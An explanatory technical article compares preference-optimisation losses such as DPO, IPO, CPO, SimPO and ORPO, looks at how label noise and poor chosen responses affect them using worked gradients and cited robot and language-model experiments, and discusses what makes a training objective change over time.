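# Objective functions that change over training in preference learning on mixed-quality data

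## How models are fine-tuned on preference pairs

Preference learning is a stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model using pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better response in each pair. Training gradually changes the model's weights to reduce an objective function, or loss, which is a formula that turns the model's current behaviour on an example into a number. Most developers use one loss throughout. Several research groups have tried losses that change during training, mainly for data in which some labels are wrong or even the better response is poor. Whether that is a good idea depends on how the ordinary losses change a model on each pair.

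### From imitation to comparison

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These products are tiny, so in practice people work with their logarithms, which add up over the tokens. A model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt is called a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning.

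Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that pretraining weights every token equally, whatever its quality, so the model cannot distinguish good answers from bad ones. The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to make those responses more probable. The loss is −log π(response), where π(response) is the probability the model assigns to the response.

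SFT trains a model to imitate its training data, including the data's faults. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, looked for such faults in machine translation by comparing human reference translations from a respected dataset with the output of a 13-billion-parameter translation model. For translation into English, the model's version scored higher than the human one 73% of the time on one automatic metric and 60% of the time on another. For translation out of English, the figures were 42% and 35%. SFT also doesn't show a model what to avoid, because the training data never includes a bad translation, such as one that drops half a clause, labeled as a mistake.

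A *preference pair* consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, which is a large part of their appeal.

### Rewards, and a leash

To learn from comparisons, one needs some account of where they come from. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, its reward, and that the probability of a judge preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference:

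P(A preferred to B) = sigma(reward of A − reward of B)

Here sigma is the logistic function, sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 1/(1 + e^(−2.2)), or 90%. Only the gap matters, so rewards of 5.2 and 3.0 give the same probability as 0.2 and −2.0. Under this model, even an honest judge will pick the worse response of that pair one time in ten.

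The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to the pairs by maximum likelihood and then trains the policy to score well on it. Left alone, the policy would drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. So the goal includes a leash:

maximise: average reward − beta · KL(policy, reference policy)

The *reference policy* is a frozen copy of the model, usually the one produced by SFT. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from this reference. It is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the log of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. Beta sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and prevents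 it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. KL is the usual choice, but *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with Bregman divergences, a wider family that includes KL.

This method works, but it takes a lot of memory and computation. Wang and colleagues note that PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm usually used for it, keeps four models in memory at once (the policy, the reference, the reward model and a value model that predicts future reward) and needs new responses from the policy at every step.

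### Four steps to a loss on pairs

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fine-tunes a model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling responses during training.

1. **Solve for the best policy.** For any given reward, the KL-penalised goal has an exact solution: best policy(y) = reference(y) · e^(reward(y)/beta) / Z. The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, note that the goal equals beta · log Z minus beta times the KL divergence between the policy and this very distribution. Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are identical.

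2. **Turn the formula round.** Take logarithms and solve for the reward: reward(y) = beta · log(best policy(y)/reference(y)) + beta · log Z. Every policy is thus the best policy for some reward, and the formula recovers that reward from the policy. The trouble is Z, a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute.

3. **Put it into Bradley-Terry.** The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same beta · log Z, so it cancels.

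4. **Fit by maximum likelihood.** Replace the unknown best policy with the policy in training, and choose its weights so that the observed labels become as probable as possible.

Beta controls how closely the policy stays to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 2.2. With beta = 1, the optimal policy is about 9 times as likely to produce the higher-reward response as the other. With beta = 0.1, it is e^22, or about 3.6 billion, times as likely.

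Canceling Z in the third step discards no useful information. Z depends only on the prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt lead to the same preferences and the same best policy.

What comes out is this:

loss = −log sigma(beta · margin)

margin = [log π(chosen) − log π(rejected)] − [log ref(chosen) − log ref(rejected)]

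where ref(·) is the probability under the reference policy. The *margin* is how much more the policy favours the chosen response than the reference did. No sampling and no reward model, just a classification loss on a fixed dataset.

DPO and its relatives are the obvious tools when the task calls for judgement and resources are modest. Alfano and colleagues themselves regard full RLHF as the stronger method when there are resources for it. In mathematics or programming, where a program can check the answer, developers can reward correctness directly, without preference labels.

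### How hard the loss pushes

The gradient is the slope of the loss, and it determines the direction and size of each update. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, writes it with respect to the margin:

gradient = −beta · sigma(−beta · margin)

The minus sign means that lowering the loss raises the margin. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so the margin is 0. With beta = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the gradient is then −0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05.

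Now let the margin reach 20. That sounds enormous, since it means the odds of chosen against rejected have grown by a factor of e^20, nearly half a billion. But log-probabilities add up over tokens. If both responses have 200 tokens, it is enough for each token of the chosen one to become about 5% more probable and each token of the rejected one about 5% less. At this point beta · margin is 2, the Bradley-Terry probability is 88%, and the gradient is −0.1 × 0.119 = −0.012. The push has shrunk to about a quarter of what it was. It never reaches zero, because no finite margin brings −log sigma to its minimum. For a pair that the policy has backwards, with a margin of −20, the gradient is −0.088. (Beta appears twice in the formula, so changing it also rescales the size of the steps.)

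This fading matters because a model can degenerate without it. Rafailov and colleagues tried raising the log-probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one, with no weighting. On a summarisation task, the resulting model repeated the word "when" over and over. They attribute this to the unconstrained lowering of probabilities.

Because the margin is a difference, it can grow even when the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. According to Alfano and colleagues, it is a known problem that DPO can move probability away from everything in the dataset and onto responses nobody has judged, which is why people usually run it for only a few passes over the data.

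### Five relatives of DPO

Much of the work since 2023 changes this formula. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) presents many of the variants in one notation, which the table below uses. The table gives the loss for a single pair, which training minimises. An *imitation term* raises the probability of the chosen response alone, as SFT does, while a *comparison term* raises it relative to that of the rejected one. If a loss has no reference policy, the margin is log π(chosen) − log π(rejected).

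| Loss | Formula | Imitation term | Reference policy | Once the chosen response is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log sigma(beta · margin) | No | Yes | Push fades but never stops |
| IPO | (margin − 1/(2·tau))² | No | Yes | Stops at a margin of 1/(2·tau), then pulls back |
| CPO | −log sigma(beta · margin) − lambda · log π(chosen) | Yes | No | Comparison fades; imitation goes on |
| ORPO | −log p(chosen) − lambda · log sigma(difference in log-odds) | Yes | No | Comparison fades; imitation goes on |
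| SimPO | −log sigma(beta · per-token margin − gamma) | No | No | Fades later, because of the target gamma |
| SLiC-HF | max(0, delta − margin) − lambda · log π(chosen) | Yes | No | Comparison stops at a lead of delta; imitation goes on |

In SimPO, the per-token margin is the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token. In ORPO, p is the exponential of a single response's average log-probability per token, and the odds of that response are p/(1 − p).

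*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, introduces IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) and objects to the assumption that pairwise preferences can be replaced with a score for each response. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) adds a practical concern about DPO, which has no separate reward model to constrain it and can drift to a policy that always gives the same answer. IPO's squared loss instead keeps the log-ratios near those of the reference model. However, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO targets a fixed improvement on the reference model rather than a correct ranking. With tau = 0.1, the target margin is 5, so if the reference model favoured the rejected response by 8, a policy that fits IPO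 perfectly still favours it by 3.

DPO has to store and run two models, which doubles the memory and time. Xu and colleagues designed CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization) to avoid this. They assume a uniform reference policy, which gives every response the same probability, so its terms cancel and the second model isn't needed. They then add an imitation term with weight 1 to keep the policy close to the chosen responses. *ORPO* (2024) goes further and combines SFT and the comparison in a single stage. SLiC-HF is about as old as DPO. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *SLiC-HF* as a simpler competitor to PPO and showed clear gains over SFT on summarising Reddit posts.

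SimPO drops the reference policy used in DPO's objective because the model doesn't use one when it generates text. The average log-probability per token roughly guides generation, but Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the chosen response scored higher than the rejected one on this measure in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO therefore trains on the measure directly. It also sets a target margin, gamma, and the training signal from a pair falls to half strength when the chosen response's lead reaches gamma. Only a small learning rate and varied data keep the model from drifting far from its starting point.

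In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) write DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC with a reference policy as one family, f(beta · margin). Only the function f differs: it is logistic for DPO, a square centred on 1/2 for IPO, and a hinge that is flat from 1 onwards for SLiC. This IPO loss is the table's version multiplied by beta squared, with tau equal to beta. It has the same target but takes smaller steps, so a learning rate from one paper may not suit another. The gradients below, calculated with beta = 0.1, illustrate the differences in the table's last column.

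| | Margin 0 | Margin 20 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.05 | −0.012 |
| IPO | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| SLiC, with reference | −0.1 | 0 |

Three losses push the model in the same direction at the start of training, but later one keeps pushing that way, one stops, and one reverses.

Which loss performs best depends on the test. Meng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with each loss and measured how often a judge model, GPT-4 Turbo, preferred its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's own, with a correction for length. SFT alone won 8.4% of the time, CPO 9.8%, SLiC-HF 10.9%, IPO 11.8%, ORPO 14.7%, DPO 15.1% and SimPO 21.5%. When they started from a version of Mistral that already followed instructions and used a benchmark of harder technical questions, CPO came first with 22.6%, followed by SimPO with 21.0%, while DPO had 16.3%. Meng and colleagues developed SimPO themselves, and they stress that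 every method needs careful tuning.

With any of these losses, tuning normally produces one formula and one set of coefficients for the whole run. Meng and colleagues recommend a fixed beta between 2.0 and 2.5 and a fixed gamma between 0.5 and 1.5. Rafailov and colleagues keep beta at 0.1 (0.5 for summarisation) throughout; the learning rate rises during the first 150 steps, but the loss function does not change. The push on a given pair does weaken as its margin grows, from 0.05 to 0.012 in the example above, but only because the policy has changed. For the same pair and the same model weights, DPO's gradient is the same at step 10 and step 10,000.

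## Flipped labels, poor examples and where fixed objectives fail

A preference pair can be faulty in two ways. Suppose the prompt asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, and a good answer is ten minutes. If the two responses are "ten minutes" and "three minutes", and the annotator picks "three minutes" by mistake, the chosen and rejected labels are swapped. This is called *label noise*. Now suppose the responses are "four minutes" and "one minute". The annotator rightly picks "four minutes", but the yolk will still be runny. *Mixed-quality data* contains many pairs like this, whose chosen responses can be poor even when the labels are right.

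An imitation term does badly on both pairs because it trains the model to give the chosen answer, whether three minutes or four. A comparison term does badly only on the swapped pair. In the other pair, it correctly favours four minutes over one, though both answers are poor.

Both faults occur in the datasets people use. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran an independent reward model over five open preference datasets to check whether the chosen response scored higher than the rejected one. In four of the five, it did so for only 70–80% of pairs. The exception was a set of coding problems, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easy to spot. Some disagreements don't reflect wrong labels, because reward models also make mistakes and some pairs are so similar that either label would do. But Im and Li cite other estimates of more than 25%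 noise in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used set of helpful and harmless dialogues.

Flipped labels and poor examples need different filters. Djuhera and colleagues removed many flipped labels by dropping pairs whose chosen response scored below the rejected one. From most of the datasets, they also removed poor examples by dropping pairs whose chosen response scored in the bottom quarter. With these filters and some on the prompts, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 54.2 over 14 benchmarks, only slightly above the 54.0 it averaged with the best original dataset. The average reached 56.0 after they put back more mathematics, code and instruction-following pairs.

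### What flips do to the target

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, work out how label noise changes the preferences that a model can recover from its data. If p is the true probability that response A beats response B, and each label flips with probability ε, then A appears as the chosen response with probability

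q = (1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p)

If the true preference for A over B is 90% and 20% of labels are flipped, A appears as the winner in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases, which reduces the odds from 9:1 to about 2.8:1. DPO's loss is lowest when beta · margin equals the log odds in the data, so with beta = 0.1 the target margin falls from 22 to about 10.5.

A stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the labels flip, because flipping multiplies the distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε (here reducing it from 40 points to 24). On this account, noise should do little more than make the margins smaller.

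But a dataset normally has one label per pair. The 74% exists only as an average over many similar pairs, and a large model that trains for long enough can memorise the individual labels, including the wrong ones. Wrong labels also produce larger gradients than right ones when the policy already favours the better response. If it does so by a margin of 20, the earlier calculation gives a DPO gradient of −0.012 for a correctly labelled pair and −0.088 for a flipped pair, about seven times as large. With 20% flips and preferences that are otherwise clear-cut, the right labels contribute an average of about 0.01 towards raising the margin, while the wrong ones contribute about 0.018 towards lowering it. The margin therefore falls until the two contributions balance, at about 14.

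Low-quality chosen responses don't change this arithmetic. If every label is right, ε is zero and DPO's target margin is correct, even when both responses are bad.

### A robot with a leg it must not use

Comparing losses on the two faults is easier when we know the true quality of the trained model's behavior. Measuring that quality is expensive and uncertain with language models, so Alfano and colleagues went back to simulated robots. Their main test uses the Ant, a four-legged robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator that earns reward for moving forward. Their modified version, the Three-Legged Ant, heavily penalizes use of the fourth leg. This imitates the usual situation in fine-tuning, where an already competent model has to learn a new constraint.

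One agent, the original, learned the ordinary task and scores about 1700 under the new rules. The other, the target, learned under the new rules and scores about 3900. The agents produced 1,280 pairs of recorded runs, each run 1,000 steps long and each pair starting from the same state. A simulated judge picked the winners, with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on the true rewards. The goal was to use each loss to turn an agent trained on the ordinary task into something like the target agent, using only these pairs.

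In the clean dataset, every pair contains one run from the target agent and one from the original agent. The noisy datasets are the same except that each label has a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of being flipped. In the mixed-quality dataset, each run comes from a randomly chosen agent. About 25% of the pairs compare two target runs, and 50% compare a target run with an original one. The other 25% compare two original runs, so even the winner is a poor example.

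Each cell in the table shows the average true reward of 25 trained agents. Alfano and colleagues tuned each loss separately for each dataset and report the best setting, so these failures remain after tuning.

| Loss | Where imitation comes in | Clean | Mixed quality | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Nowhere | 3683 | 3117 | 2314 | 118 | −3828 |
| IPO | SFT stage beforehand | 3618 | 2937 | 3162 | 2392 | 1133 |
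| DPO | SFT stage beforehand | 3528 | 2766 | 3082 | 2530 | 1519 |
| CPO | In the loss | 3450 | 2322 | 2967 | 2427 | 2000 |
| ORPO | In the loss | 3087 | 2500 | 2841 | 2359 | 1953 |
| SFT | The whole loss | 3287 | 2344 | 2733 | 2345 | 2049 |

SimPO scores highest of these losses on clean and mixed-quality data, though its 180-point lead over IPO on mixed-quality data may be due to chance, since the standard errors are 185 and 85. With 30% of labels flipped, SimPO's agents average −3828, a drop too large to be chance, while the original agent scores 1700 without further training. DPO and IPO also end up below 1700. SFT scores highest at this noise level, at 2049, with CPO and ORPO close behind, but it reaches only 2344 on mixed-quality data. None of these losses reaches the target agent's 3900 on any dataset, though some that the same researchers found by automated search come close.

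### Why each term fails where it does

SFT scores almost exactly the same on mixed-quality data (2344) as with 20% flips (2345). SFT ignores the rejected runs, so all that matters is which agent produced the chosen ones. In the clean dataset, that is nearly always the target agent. The original agent supplies about 20% of the chosen runs with 20% flips and about 25% in the mixed-quality dataset. Both faults therefore affect an imitation loss in the same way, by adding the original agent's runs to the chosen set. The damage is limited because the policy that minimises the SFT loss reproduces the mixture of chosen runs, and a mixture of a good agent and a mediocre one performs worse than the good agent but does not fail badly.

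A comparison term also uses the rejected run, which helps on mixed-quality data. Half of those pairs still compare the target agent with the original one, and their labels are almost always right. A pair of two original runs does less harm than it does in SFT, because the loss depends on the gap between them and doesn't require the better run to become likely.

With flipped labels, the same term lowers the probability of good runs without limit, and the lost probability can go to behaviour that neither agent showed. SimPO's score, thousands of points below that of either agent, fits this explanation. SimPO has no reference policy to constrain it, while DPO and IPO start from one that has already had 10 passes of SFT over the data.

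Alfano and colleagues conclude that losses with an imitation term are much more robust to noise, and that losses without one do better on mixed-quality data. The table supports them at 30% flips, although SLiC-HF, which has an imitation term, drops to 1135, level with IPO. At 10% flips, however, DPO and IPO beat SFT by more than 300 points, and at 20% DPO still has the highest score of the six. Training length is also a confounder. SimPO trained on comparisons for all 12 passes over the data, while DPO and IPO did so for only two, so SimPO's comparison term had six times as long to harm the model.

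Some fixed losses also stop comparing runs too early. RRHF, an older ranking loss, switches off its comparison term as soon as the chosen run is more probable than the rejected one. SLiC-HF waits until the lead reaches a margin, delta. Alfano and colleagues added a linear loss, LPO, that never switches off. On clean data, RRHF scores 2789, SLiC-HF 3255 and LPO 3774. The order is the same on mixed-quality data (2245, 2478 and 2841) and even with 30% of labels flipped (330, 1135 and 1569). So continuing to widen the lead isn't what makes a loss fail under noise, at least when the loss is combined with an imitation term. Changing the reference penalty had a smaller effect. With 30% of labels flipped, DPO scored 1519, and a version using the Jensen-Shannon divergence in place of KL scored 1633.

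### The pattern on a second robot

The same researchers repeated part of the experiment on the Hopper, a one-legged robot. Here the policy starts from random weights and has to learn the whole task from 5,120 pairs from an expert that scores 2100 and a bad agent that scores 900.

| Loss | Clean | Mixed quality | 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 2027 | 1460 | 1794 |
| IPO | 2049 | 1606 | 739 |
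| DPO | 1796 | 458 | 693 |
| CPO | 2078 | 1078 | 1813 |
| ORPO | 2022 | 1039 | 1710 |

On mixed-quality data, the pattern holds only partly. IPO and SimPO, which have no imitation term, beat CPO and ORPO, which do only a little better than the bad agent. But DPO, which also has no imitation term, comes last by a long way. (Alfano and colleagues write that only SimPO clearly beats the bad agent here, but they report a higher score for IPO.) With 10% of labels flipped, CPO does best, as expected, but SimPO nearly matches it, and only DPO and IPO fall below the bad agent.

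They report no results for the Hopper at higher flip rates, so SimPO might still have collapsed at 20% or 30%. SimPO also needed an unusually large target margin, gamma = 10, to perform well. Using imitation for noise and comparison for mixed quality is therefore a rule of thumb drawn mostly from one robot. But results on both robots show that the best of these losses on one kind of faulty data can be among the worst on another.

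### Language models with flipped labels

Huang, Ban and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization*, flipped 20% of the labels in two datasets and trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with DPO. The flipped labels lowered test accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that the trained policy ranks correctly, from about 64% to 58% on HH-RLHF and from about 68% to 64% on SHP, a collection of preferences from Reddit. Since guessing gives 50%, DPO lost over 40% of its advantage over guessing on HH-RLHF and over 20% on SHP.

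The HH-RLHF labels were already noisy before any were flipped. If a quarter of them were wrong, flipping 20% at random raises the total to 35%, and even a perfect model could score only 75% on test pairs with the original 25% noise. Huang and colleagues also warn that low-quality chosen responses may erode a model's existing ability to hold a conversation, which test accuracy wouldn't reveal.

How much a given flip rate hurts depends on the data, and Im and Li have a theory of why. A language model turns each prompt into a vector, called an embedding. They consider a simple task with two possible answers, in which the prompts that call for one answer cluster around one direction and the prompts that call for the other cluster around another. Their theorem covers a limited number of training steps, as in real fine-tuning, rather than training until the loss stops falling. Suppose the two directions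 are far enough apart, there are N examples, and the flip rate is below one half by a gap that shrinks roughly as 1/√N. Then, with high probability, the share of new pairs that the policy ranks wrongly is at most

c · exp(−d · t² / (5 · (2 + t)))

where c is a constant, d is the length of the embedding and t measures how tight the clusters are. With d = 4096, as in Llama-3.1-8B, a tightness of 1/8 makes the exponential about 0.002. Halving the tightness makes it about 0.2.

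The flip rate ε doesn't appear in this bound, but it affects the number of examples needed, which grows at least in proportion to 1/(t² · (1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors. Raising the flip rate from 10% to 30% multiplies that quantity by 4, and raising it to 40% multiplies it by 16. At 50% the labels carry no information and the expected error is one half.

Im and Li tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B, using datasets of statements that a model with a certain disposition would or would not endorse. The distance between the average embeddings of the two kinds of statement was 18.3 for "willingness to make acausal trades" (bargains with parties one can't communicate with), but only 5.1 for "desire to remove safety precautions". They raised the flip rate from 0 to 50% in steps of 5 points, with ten training runs for each setting. Accuracy held up until a higher flip rate on the well-separated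 behaviour, and began a nearly linear decline much sooner on the other. The pattern was the same for DPO, IPO and SLiC.

Separation depends on the model as well as the data. For the safety-precautions statements, it was 3.3 in a smaller Llama model and 7.2 in the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The instruction-tuned model withstood noise best, and the smaller model worst. Im and Li suggest measuring separation before training and using a noise-robust loss when it is low.

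These results are fairly good news about label noise, at least in tasks with clear answers. But the theorem and the experiments concern only whether the policy ranks pairs correctly, and a policy can do that while writing poor responses. They also don't address mixed-quality data, where the labels may already be right.

### Correcting a fixed loss for noise

If label noise is the problem, a fixed loss can account for it by modeling the noise directly. This is the strongest alternative to an objective that changes during training, because it adds little overhead and needs no schedule.

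cDPO does this by replacing each hard label with a soft one:

loss = −(1 − ε) · log sigma(beta · margin) − ε · log sigma(−beta · margin)

This adds a constant, beta · ε, to DPO's gradient for every pair, which is 0.02 when beta = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. At a margin of 20, the gradient changes from −0.012 to +0.008, so the loss now pulls the margin back towards a target of about 14. For a flipped pair with a margin of −20, it changes from −0.088 to −0.068. cDPO mostly stops margins from growing too large, and it weakens the pull of this wrong label by less than a quarter. It also doesn't recover the true preference. In the example above, the 74% in the noisy data becomes 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 64%, which is further from 90%.

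rDPO has the opposite character. Qu and colleagues describe it as a debiased loss that offsets the effect of wrong labels. The standard way to build one is

loss = [(1 − ε) · DPO loss with the given label − ε · DPO loss with the label swapped] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels, so its target is the true 90%. However, it keeps pushing the margin up no matter how large the margin already is. With the same numbers, it subtracts 0.033 from DPO's gradient for every pair, so at a margin of 20 the gradient is −0.045 instead of −0.012. This is risky when each pair has only one label and the model can memorise it.

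Dr.DPO and ROPO don't rely on a single correction formula. Dr.DPO uses distributionally robust optimisation, which trains for the worst case among data distributions close to the observed one. ROPO shrinks the gradients of uncertain pairs and alternates between training and filtering out noisy pairs, so it is only partly a fixed-objective method.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that guarding against every possible shift in the data is too cautious, because developers usually control the prompts and responses, and the labels are the main source of doubt. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from a soft score q, such as the share of annotators who prefer response A, and moves it against the policy's current ranking by up to √(rho · q · (1 − q)), where rho sets the amount of caution. With rho = 0.1, a score of 74% drops to 60% if the policy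 already favours A, whereas 99% drops only to 96%. This penalises large margins where the preference is weak. With labels of 0 or 1, the adjustment is zero, so DPO-PRO is identical to DPO unless the labels are smoothed first.

Kim and colleagues tested it on Phi-3-mini, a small language model, with the UltraFeedback dataset. The table shows the percentage of the trained model's responses that beat the dataset's chosen response, as scored by a reward model and by GPT-4o-mini.

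| Method | Reward model, no flips | 30% flips | 60% flips | GPT-4o-mini, no flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr.DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, rho = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, rho = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

The DPO-PRO paper reports that DPO-PRO beats the baselines at all noise levels on the reward-model measures, but with 30% of labels flipped, Dr.DPO comes first with both judges and even plain DPO is ahead of DPO-PRO. DPO-PRO's clearest gains come at 60% flips, an unusual setting in which most labels are wrong. A method that learns less from its labels has an advantage there, so these gains don't show that DPO-PRO finds the true preferences.

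In a second experiment, language models wrote reward functions for a maternal health programme that has to ration its phone calls. DPO-PRO's win rate was 35.3% without noise and 63.9% with 30% of labels flipped, while DPO's fell from 55.0% to 45.0%. Robustness can explain a small loss under noise, but hardly a gain of almost 29 points, so these scores probably vary a lot from run to run.

All these methods assume something about the noise. cDPO and rDPO need the flip rate, and in their simplest form they apply the same rate to every pair, although real annotators presumably err more often on close calls. This difference may matter less than it seems, since Alfano and colleagues got much the same results with uniform flips as with a judge who made more mistakes on close calls. DPO-PRO doesn't need a flip rate, but it needs soft scores that reflect how doubtful each preference is.

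None of these methods deals with a poor chosen response. In the four-minute egg pair, the label is right and almost everyone would agree with it. The correct flip rate is therefore zero, which reduces cDPO and rDPO to DPO, and q is close to 1, which makes DPO-PRO's penalty nearly vanish. Reinterpreting the label would not help, because two excellent answers can have the same reward gap as two bad ones. Detecting that four minutes is a poor answer requires an outside measure of quality, such as the reward model that Djuhera and colleagues used for filtering.

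Still, a corrected loss might not need to detect poor responses. On the ant, the comparison losses without an imitation term already did best on mixed-quality data, but they did poorly under heavy noise. If a correction fixed that, one fixed loss could work for both mixed-quality and noisy data. Alfano and colleagues did not include cDPO, rDPO, Dr.DPO or DPO-PRO in their comparison, so the ant results don't rule this out.

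## What counts as an objective that changes over training

Papers on preference learning use the words "dynamic", "adaptive" and "schedule" loosely. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as giving each example a "dynamic" weight, though its loss function never changes. *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes a "schedule" of betas, but each pair's beta stays fixed throughout training. Identifying which methods change their objective during training requires a stricter definition.

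### A test with frozen weights

Save a copy of the model partway through training, pick one preference pair and compute the gradient of the loss. Now keep the weights and the pair as they are, change only the step number or the record of what happened earlier in the run, and compute the gradient again. The objective is fixed if the two gradients are the same, apart from an overall scale:

gradient(weights, pair, step, history) = c(step, history) · g(weights, pair)

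Here g is a gradient that does not depend on the training step or the history, and c is a positive number that is the same for every pair and every setting of the weights. If no such c and g exist, the objective changes over training.

The factor c excludes learning-rate schedules. In plain gradient descent, each step is the learning rate times the gradient, so doubling the loss on every pair has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. But c must be the same for all pairs, because doubling the loss on only half of them changes what the model learns and so counts as a change of objective. An optimiser's use of past gradients, such as Adam's averaging, doesn't count, because the test uses the gradient before the optimiser processes it.

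Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters in practice. In *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) used automated search to find losses for reinforcement learning agents in small grid worlds. They gave one learned loss two extra inputs, the fraction of training completed and the logarithm of the run's total length. This loss beat the one without those inputs at every run length they tried. Adding a simple hand-designed learning-rate schedule to the loss without the inputs made no significant difference, although a better schedule might have helped.

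### Hard cases

**Plain DPO has a fixed objective.** Its gradient on a pair fades only as the margin grows, and the margin can't grow while the model's parameters are frozen. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) rewrites DPO's gradient as that of a weighted difference between two log-probabilities, with the weight treated as a constant. The weight depends on the current policy, the reference and the pair, but not on the training step, so the objective is fixed even though this form makes it look like a loss that adapts to the model. Online DPO, which samples new pairs from the current policy and has a reward model label them, also has a fixed objective. Its data change during training, but the same parameters would produce the same distribution of pairs at any step.

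**SFT followed by DPO** has a changing objective if the two stages count as a single run. The gradient involves only the chosen response before the switch and both the chosen and rejected responses after it, so the two gradients differ by more than a scale factor. Because this standard recipe already changes its objective abruptly, an experiment that compares it with a gradual shift tests gradual change against abrupt change. Testing whether change helps at all requires a fixed baseline that contains both the SFT and preference terms throughout, such as CPO or ORPO.

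Changing beta midway through training changes the objective. The table shows how doubling beta affects DPO's gradient with respect to the margin.

| Margin | beta = 0.1 | beta = 0.2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −0.088 | −0.196 | 2.2 |
| 0 | −0.050 | −0.100 | 2.0 |
| 20 | −0.012 | −0.004 | 0.3 |

Every margin is zero at the start of DPO training, so doubling beta then has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Kruzhilov measured gradients at the first step and found them proportional to beta to within about 2% over a 20-fold range of beta. Once the margins spread out, doubling beta scales the gradients of examples with different margins by different factors.

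**A beta computed from the current batch is fixed, unless the rule has a memory.** Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, set beta for each batch by a formula that, with their usual starting value of 0.1, is

beta = [1 + α · (M − M0)] · 0.1

M is the batch's average margin multiplied by 0.1, M0 is a threshold, and α controls how strongly beta depends on M. If M0 is a constant, the weights and the batch completely determine beta, so the objective is fixed when defined over batches rather than pairs. But Wu and colleagues suggest using a running average of M over earlier batches as the threshold. With α = 0.5 and a batch with M = 2, beta is 0.19 if the running average is 0.2, and 0.1 if it is 2. Beta differs even though the weights and the batch are the same, so this version of the objective changes over training.

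The version with a memory, which uses a running average as its threshold, can keep beta steadier than a constant threshold does. If M climbs from 0 to 2 over a run, beta rises from 0.1 to 0.2 with a constant threshold of 0, but stays close to 0.1 with a running average, which rises with M. The test classifies rules but doesn't measure how far the loss moves.

**Replacing the reference policy during training changes the objective.** *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) includes a method that copies the current policy into the reference at fixed intervals. Each copy leaves the policy's weights unchanged but resets every margin to zero. With beta = 0.1, the push on a pair with a margin of 20 rises from 0.012 to 0.05, while the push on a pair with a margin of −20 falls from 0.088 to 0.05.

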